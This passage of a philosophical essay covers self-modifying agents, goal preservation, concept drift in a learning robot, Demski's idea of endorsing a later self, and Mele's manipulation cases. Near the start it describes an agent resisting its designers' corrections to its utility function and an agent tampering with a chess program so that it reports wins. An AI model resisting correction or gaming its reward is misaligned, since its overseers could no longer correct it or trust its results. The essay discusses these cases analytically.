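The proof assumes that the agent knows what modification each action would make and that nobody else can modify it. It also assumes that the modifications themselves don't affect the utility of a course of events or what the agent expects to observe. The result doesn't cover situations that the agent's own choices rule out, so its later self might be disposed to act terribly in one of those. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, whereas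 the newer theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that changes the agent's rewards but not its utility function.

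### When it pays to change a goal

An agent that judges everything by its present goal can still have a good reason to change that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that it should do so if and only if it expects the change to lead to better results by its old utility function. They think this will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can see at least part of its utility function.

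In one example, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them has visibly changed its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both have done this, neither gets anything. Promises work in a similar way. An agent may want to promise Alice a reward for treating it well, but once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her, and Alice can foresee this. If she can see that the agent has made itself hate breaking its word, she can trust it.

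In Miller and colleagues' example, changing the goal is itself the act that serves the old goal. The other negotiator gives way because of what it sees in the agent's utility function, so the agent couldn't get the same result by leaving the function alone and behaving differently. The example is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' theorem because it drops the assumption that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has modified itself.

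An agent that approves each change by its current goal may end up working against its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. So that they can trust each other, both change their goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave the world with 4 million of each, while joining the third machine would produce 30 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war is worth (4 + 4)/2 = 4 million and joining is worth (0 + 30)/2 = 15 million, so they join. The first machine now hates paperclips, though it agreed to both changes because each served the goal it had at the time.

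The machine could have protected itself by writing its second goal so that it would refuse any later change that was worse by the standard of its first goal. But the thumbtack machine would then have had less reason to trust it. An ally wants the new goal to replace the old one, and under this condition the machine would still use the old goal to judge later changes.

### The same code with a new meaning

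Miller and colleagues think that when an agent gives itself an easy source of utility, we were mistaken about what it wanted. On their view, the hedonistic chess agent did not abandon its goal. It was always trying to maximise a number, and winning was only a means. A structural theorist could agree, because the agent was disposed from the start to take the easy route if it found one. A historical theorist could reply that its designers built it to win at chess and that it malfunctioned. So whether typing the command changes the agent's goal depends on whether that goal was to win or to maximise the number.

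The theorem about realistic agents has a related gap. It concerns changes to the utility function, but a utility function can stay the same while its content changes. Suppose Joan grows too old to prune and gets a robot whose utility each year is the share of her trees that are healthy. The line of code for this utility doesn't define "healthy" but relies on a concept that the robot has learned from photographs and keeps refining. Over the years, most of the new photographs come from heavily sprayed orchards, and the robot comes to count a tree as healthy if it has no insects. It starts spraying everything. Nobody has edited the line of code, and the robot has never decided to change its goal. Like Helen's intention to bring her uncle water, the goal has kept its wording and perhaps lost its content. No ontological crisis alerted anyone, because the robot could always apply its goal.

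Whether a realistic agent would prevent this depends on how we describe the learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that a program that learns still follows a single policy in their sense, because a policy is a rule for responding to everything that has happened so far. We can likewise treat the robot's utility function as a single rule that scores each course of events using whatever concept of health the robot has by then. On this description the robot never modifies its goal, so the theorem doesn't rule out drift in the concept, however large. The robot would then be very like the hedonistic agent, because it would gain by seeking out photographs that made the concept looser. If 60 per cent of the trees count as healthy now and 90 per cent would count under a looser concept, its yearly utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without any gardening.

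Alternatively, we can treat every refinement of the concept as a new utility function. A realistic robot would then judge each refinement by its present concept and want to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues mention this danger for agents that are supposed to learn their goals. The robot would be safe from drift, but it would keep its present mistakes. For example, it might never accept that a tree with perfect leaves can be dying at the roots.

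Joan wants the robot to accept corrections but resist changes of content. To do that, it needs to know what "healthy" originally meant, and neither way of writing its utility function specifies this.

### Whether anything has to stay fixed

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about minds and artificial agents, argues that we should not expect any part of a growing mind to be finished. He calls a mental element "provisional" when it is right to treat it as open to revision. An idea can therefore be provisional even if a mind wrongly treats it as settled, or if nobody ever revises it. One of his examples is the mathematical concept of a function, which mathematicians extended repeatedly while keeping much of its character, such as the fact that the output of one function can serve as the input of another.

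He suspects that every element of a mind is at least slightly provisional, partly because of how minds understand themselves. A mind that learns more about itself also becomes more complicated, so it never understands itself completely, and the whole always remains open to revision. Since each element gets its meaning from its place in the whole, each will take on new implications as the mind grows. If this is right, it applies to goals as much as to beliefs.

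The last step relies on something like a structural theory of content. If an idea gets its meaning from its relations to a thinker's other ideas, then growth anywhere among those ideas may alter it a little. On Putnam's view, chemistry transformed what people believed about water without changing what "water" referred to. Someone who accepts this can agree that our understanding of every goal is open to revision but deny that what the goal is about is equally open. Benson-Tilsen's term also doesn't distinguish correcting an idea from changing its content, because he takes revision as evidence that the idea was provisional before, and either kind of revision would be evidence of that.

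In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, an online dialogue, one speaker goes further and argues that real agents can't choose to keep their values fixed, because they keep meeting things they have no attitude towards yet, and because every change of belief is also a change of value, though often too small to show in behaviour. The speaker allows that a particular agent may happen to reach a picture of the world that serves it until it dies. The first reason seems true of people, who often have to decide what they think of something new. The second is less clear, since Joan can learn the date of the last frost without caring about anything differently.

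The natural objection is that an agent needs a fixed standard by which to judge revisions. Miller and colleagues argue that a machine deciding whether to want thumbtacks instead of paperclips has to compare the two goals by some standard, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If every standard were in doubt at once, the machine would have no reason to prefer one revision to another, and a goal that assigned every outcome a value of 1 would be as good as any other.

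Benson-Tilsen's view doesn't require an agent to doubt everything at once. An agent needs a standard each time it considers a revision, but it need not use the same standard every time. Otto Neurath compared the growth of knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who may eventually replace every plank but can't take the whole ship apart at once. But the paperclip machine revised its goal one step at a time, with a standard for each step, and ended up wanting the opposite of what it first wanted. So piecemeal revision ensures that an agent has a reason for its next change, but not that it would have accepted the whole series of changes at the beginning.

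### Endorsing a later self

Demski has proposed a way for one mind to judge another without requiring that they already agree. He says that an agent with beliefs P1 "endorses" the beliefs P2 about some matter X if

P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p

The left-hand side is the probability the first agent gives to X, supposing that the second agent gives it probability p. If the two sides are equal, the first agent is ready to adopt the second's belief. In Demski's example, Alice and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. Bob then looks at the coin and becomes nearly certain how it landed. Alice hasn't looked, but she knows that his belief now depends on the coin, so she endorses it.

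Suppose Alice thinks that Bob reads a coin correctly 99 times in 100, and that he is always 99 per cent confident in his reading. The chance that the coin is heads and Bob believes it is heads is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the chance that it is tails and he believes it is heads is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If she learns that he is 99 per cent confident of heads, her own probability becomes 0.495/(0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99, which matches his, so she endorses his belief. If she thought he misread one coin in ten but was just as confident, her probability would be only 0.9, and she would not endorse it. Bob doesn't endorse Alice's original belief that heads and tails are equally likely. Demski considers this asymmetry essential, because an agent that could endorse only its own opinions could never improve.

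The same idea applies to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if, on learning what he chose, she would make the same choice to pursue that goal. An agent can therefore ask whether it endorses the self it is about to become. The chess agent that keeps its goal would not endorse the play of a successor that didn't care about winning, but it might endorse one that had studied more games. Bas van Fraassen's "reflection principle" says that people should always trust their own future beliefs in this way. Demski disagrees because someone who plans to get drunk tonight has no reason to trust what she will believe at midnight.

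Endorsement doesn't always let an agent rank its possible successors by how much it trusts them. Demski suggested that we trust Carol more than Bob if we would still follow her after hearing his advice, and expected this to give a consistent ranking. A reader found a counterexample in which the ranking is circular. One adviser guesses how a coin landed and is wrong 25% of the time, a second is wrong 1% of the time, and a third reports only whether the second is wrong this time. We would follow the second over the first, and the first over the third, whose report alone tells us nothing about the coin. But we would also follow the third over the second, because if the third says the second is wrong, we should do the opposite of what the second advises.

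The quotation marks in Demski's formula raise a deeper difficulty. The X on the left belongs to the first agent's picture of the world, whereas P2(X) is a state of another mind that may divide the world up differently. Demski explains that the quotation marks stand for a translation between the two. This is easy with the coin, because Alice and Bob have the same concept of heads. But suppose Joan's robot learns at the start that in ten years it will be 99 per cent sure that a certain tree is "healthy". It may conclude that the tree will be thriving if it translates the word as "healthy", but it will conclude something quite different if it translates it as "free of insects". The robot therefore has to know what its later self will mean before it can decide whether to endorse that self's beliefs.

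Demski holds that when the formula is satisfied, the first agent is treating the other's state as a belief about X, so endorsement can itself support an interpretation. But endorsement can't always determine which interpretation is correct. On Edwin's island, every bird flew and nothing else did, so someone who trusted Edwin's judgment about aves could have satisfied the formula equally well by translating "ave" as "bird" or as "flying thing".

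Demski distinguishes endorsement, a relation that can hold between any two agents, from "legitimacy", which is what people should care about when their minds change. He calls a way of reasoning legitimate if it reliably tends towards the truth, as correct proofs and careful science do. Taking a pill that makes you want to murder someone is not legitimate. A change may be legitimate even if the person didn't endorse it beforehand, as when a child refuses to do mathematics homework but later comes to love mathematics because she had to do it. Still, Demski thinks it would be wrong to build a powerful machine that overrode what people endorse whenever its builders' idea of legitimacy required it.

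We know roughly what it is for a belief to be true, so we have some idea what a change of beliefs should tend towards. It is much less clear what a change of goals should tend towards. The speaker in the dialogue doubts that we can assess a change of values by looking at the new values, because in the extreme case there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge them. The alternative is to look at how the change came about and whether it respected the person's self-determination. But the speaker admits that a strict version of this test would condemn most ways of bringing up children.

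### Ann's values and Beth's

How a change came about also bears on whether the resulting reasons belong to the agent. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes Ann, who works at philosophy twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided after years of reflection that many other things matter more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work, thinks over her new priorities and fully approves of them. She now has the same values as Ann, but Ann acquired hers over a lifetime.

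Harry Frankfurt's view implies that Beth's devotion to philosophy is her own, just as Ann's is, though many people feel that only Ann's is. He held that people are responsible for acting on a desire if they are wholeheartedly behind it and it fits well with the rest of their attitudes. In that case, he wrote in 2002, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Even if a manipulator gave someone a new character, on Frankfurt's view that person would be responsible for what it led to. He reasoned that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he saw no relevant difference between natural forces and another person's designs. Philosophers call this kind of view internalist or structural because it makes responsibility depend only on the agent's psychology at the time of the action.

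Cyr, in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, quotes a case of Mele's that is harder for Frankfurt. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young he sometimes felt guilty about torturing animals, so he deliberately hardened himself. Another Beth was selfish as a teenager and worked hard to become exceptionally kind. One night, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up surprised by a desire to kill her neighbour George, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon. The next night the psychologists restore her old values. When she kills George, she meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Chuck does, but it is hard to believe that she is responsible for the murder.

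Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a condition he designed for such cases. It says that someone is not responsible for an action if the following are all true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them so that the action attracted her.
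4. As a result, she either could not bring herself to do otherwise or could do so only because of other values that the manipulation had given her.

The killer Beth meets all four conditions. The philosopher Beth may not meet the first, since her old values were probably compatible with wanting to spend a Saturday at her desk. Mele's condition therefore doesn't fully explain the intuition about her and Ann.

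The condition rules out a certain kind of past but doesn't require an agent to have a past. Mele chose this weaker claim because he doesn't know whether a being like Swampman, who came into existence fully formed, could be responsible for its first action, and he wants his theory to be compatible with either answer. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that several philosophers take the same approach to autonomy, which they think requires that a person not have been manipulated in certain ways.

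In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza further require that an agent own the mechanism that produces her action, such as her ordinary practical reasoning. In their view, she comes to own it by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing herself as someone whose choices affect the world and as a fair target of reactions such as gratitude and resentment. These beliefs must also be based, in an appropriate way, on her evidence. A child usually acquires them by seeing what her actions do and how people respond. If brainwashers implanted them in Beth, her beliefs about herself would be correct but would not be based on her evidence in the appropriate way.

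Mele doubts that ownership requires so much. He describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that people do deserve them. The next morning Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit because surgeons implanted that belief. This seems to be because they changed his opinion of his kindness without changing how kind he is.

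Cyr defends the structural view by separating whether someone is responsible from how responsible she is. Chuck made himself cruel, whereas the killer Beth had no control over becoming cruel, and luck reduces control. Beth may therefore still be responsible, but much less so than Chuck. This explains why the two cases seem so different, but it is a substantial concession to the historical side, because Beth's past still affects how much we can blame her. A review of Mele's book *Manipulated Agents* suggests another defence. Frankfurt could say that a manipulated person doesn't really identify with her new desires, because she isn't herself that day. But if the only reason she isn't herself is how she came to be this way, Frankfurt would have to give up his claim that history is irrelevant.

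### A change the agent asked for

Suppose that Beth the philosopher envies Ann and asks the brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Mele's condition no longer counts against her responsibility, because she consented. Her new values may still not be her own, since the condition describes only one way of failing to be responsible. Frankfurt's view is hard to accept here, because it implies that her new values are just as much her own as if the dean had arranged the brainwashing without her knowledge.

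Suppose an agent asks brainwashers to make her eager to work. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, whether the resulting actions are her own doing depends on what she can tell afterwards. If she remembers asking and recognises her eagerness as what she asked for, she has good evidence that they are. If she also had the brainwashers erase her memory of asking, she would lose that evidence, even though she had consented.

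Choosing a change may also make someone responsible for its results without making the new desires her own. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian can be responsible because he chose to drink. A man who knowingly takes a drug that makes him violent is to blame for what he does, but the violent urge may feel foreign to him. Beth seems to have a better claim to her new values than he has to his urge if she chose Ann's values because she already thought her own work deserved more of her time, and if she still thinks so on later reflection. Her old reasons then support her new ones, as Ann's roughly did over a longer period.

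Not every self-modifying agent meets this standard. The ignorant chess agent types the command without foreseeing its effect, so it doesn't knowingly choose the change. The paperclip machine understands and approves of its second change, but only under threat of war and only by the standard of a goal it had adopted to please an ally. The hedonistic agent gets what it wanted, but its utility function now returns 1 whatever happens. That gives it no reason to do one thing rather than another, so there are no reasons left that might or might not be its own.

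Consent also covers only what the agent understood. Suppose Joan is tired of resenting the orchard and asks for a treatment that will make her love it. She has in mind the pleasure her father took in the trees. The doctors think of love as being unable to bear separation, and she wakes up with a dread of ever leaving the valley. The doctors would say they gave her the love she asked for, but she never agreed to this dread. On Mele's view, whether she can disown what she does out of the dread depends partly on whether she consented to having it, and therefore on what her request meant when she made it.
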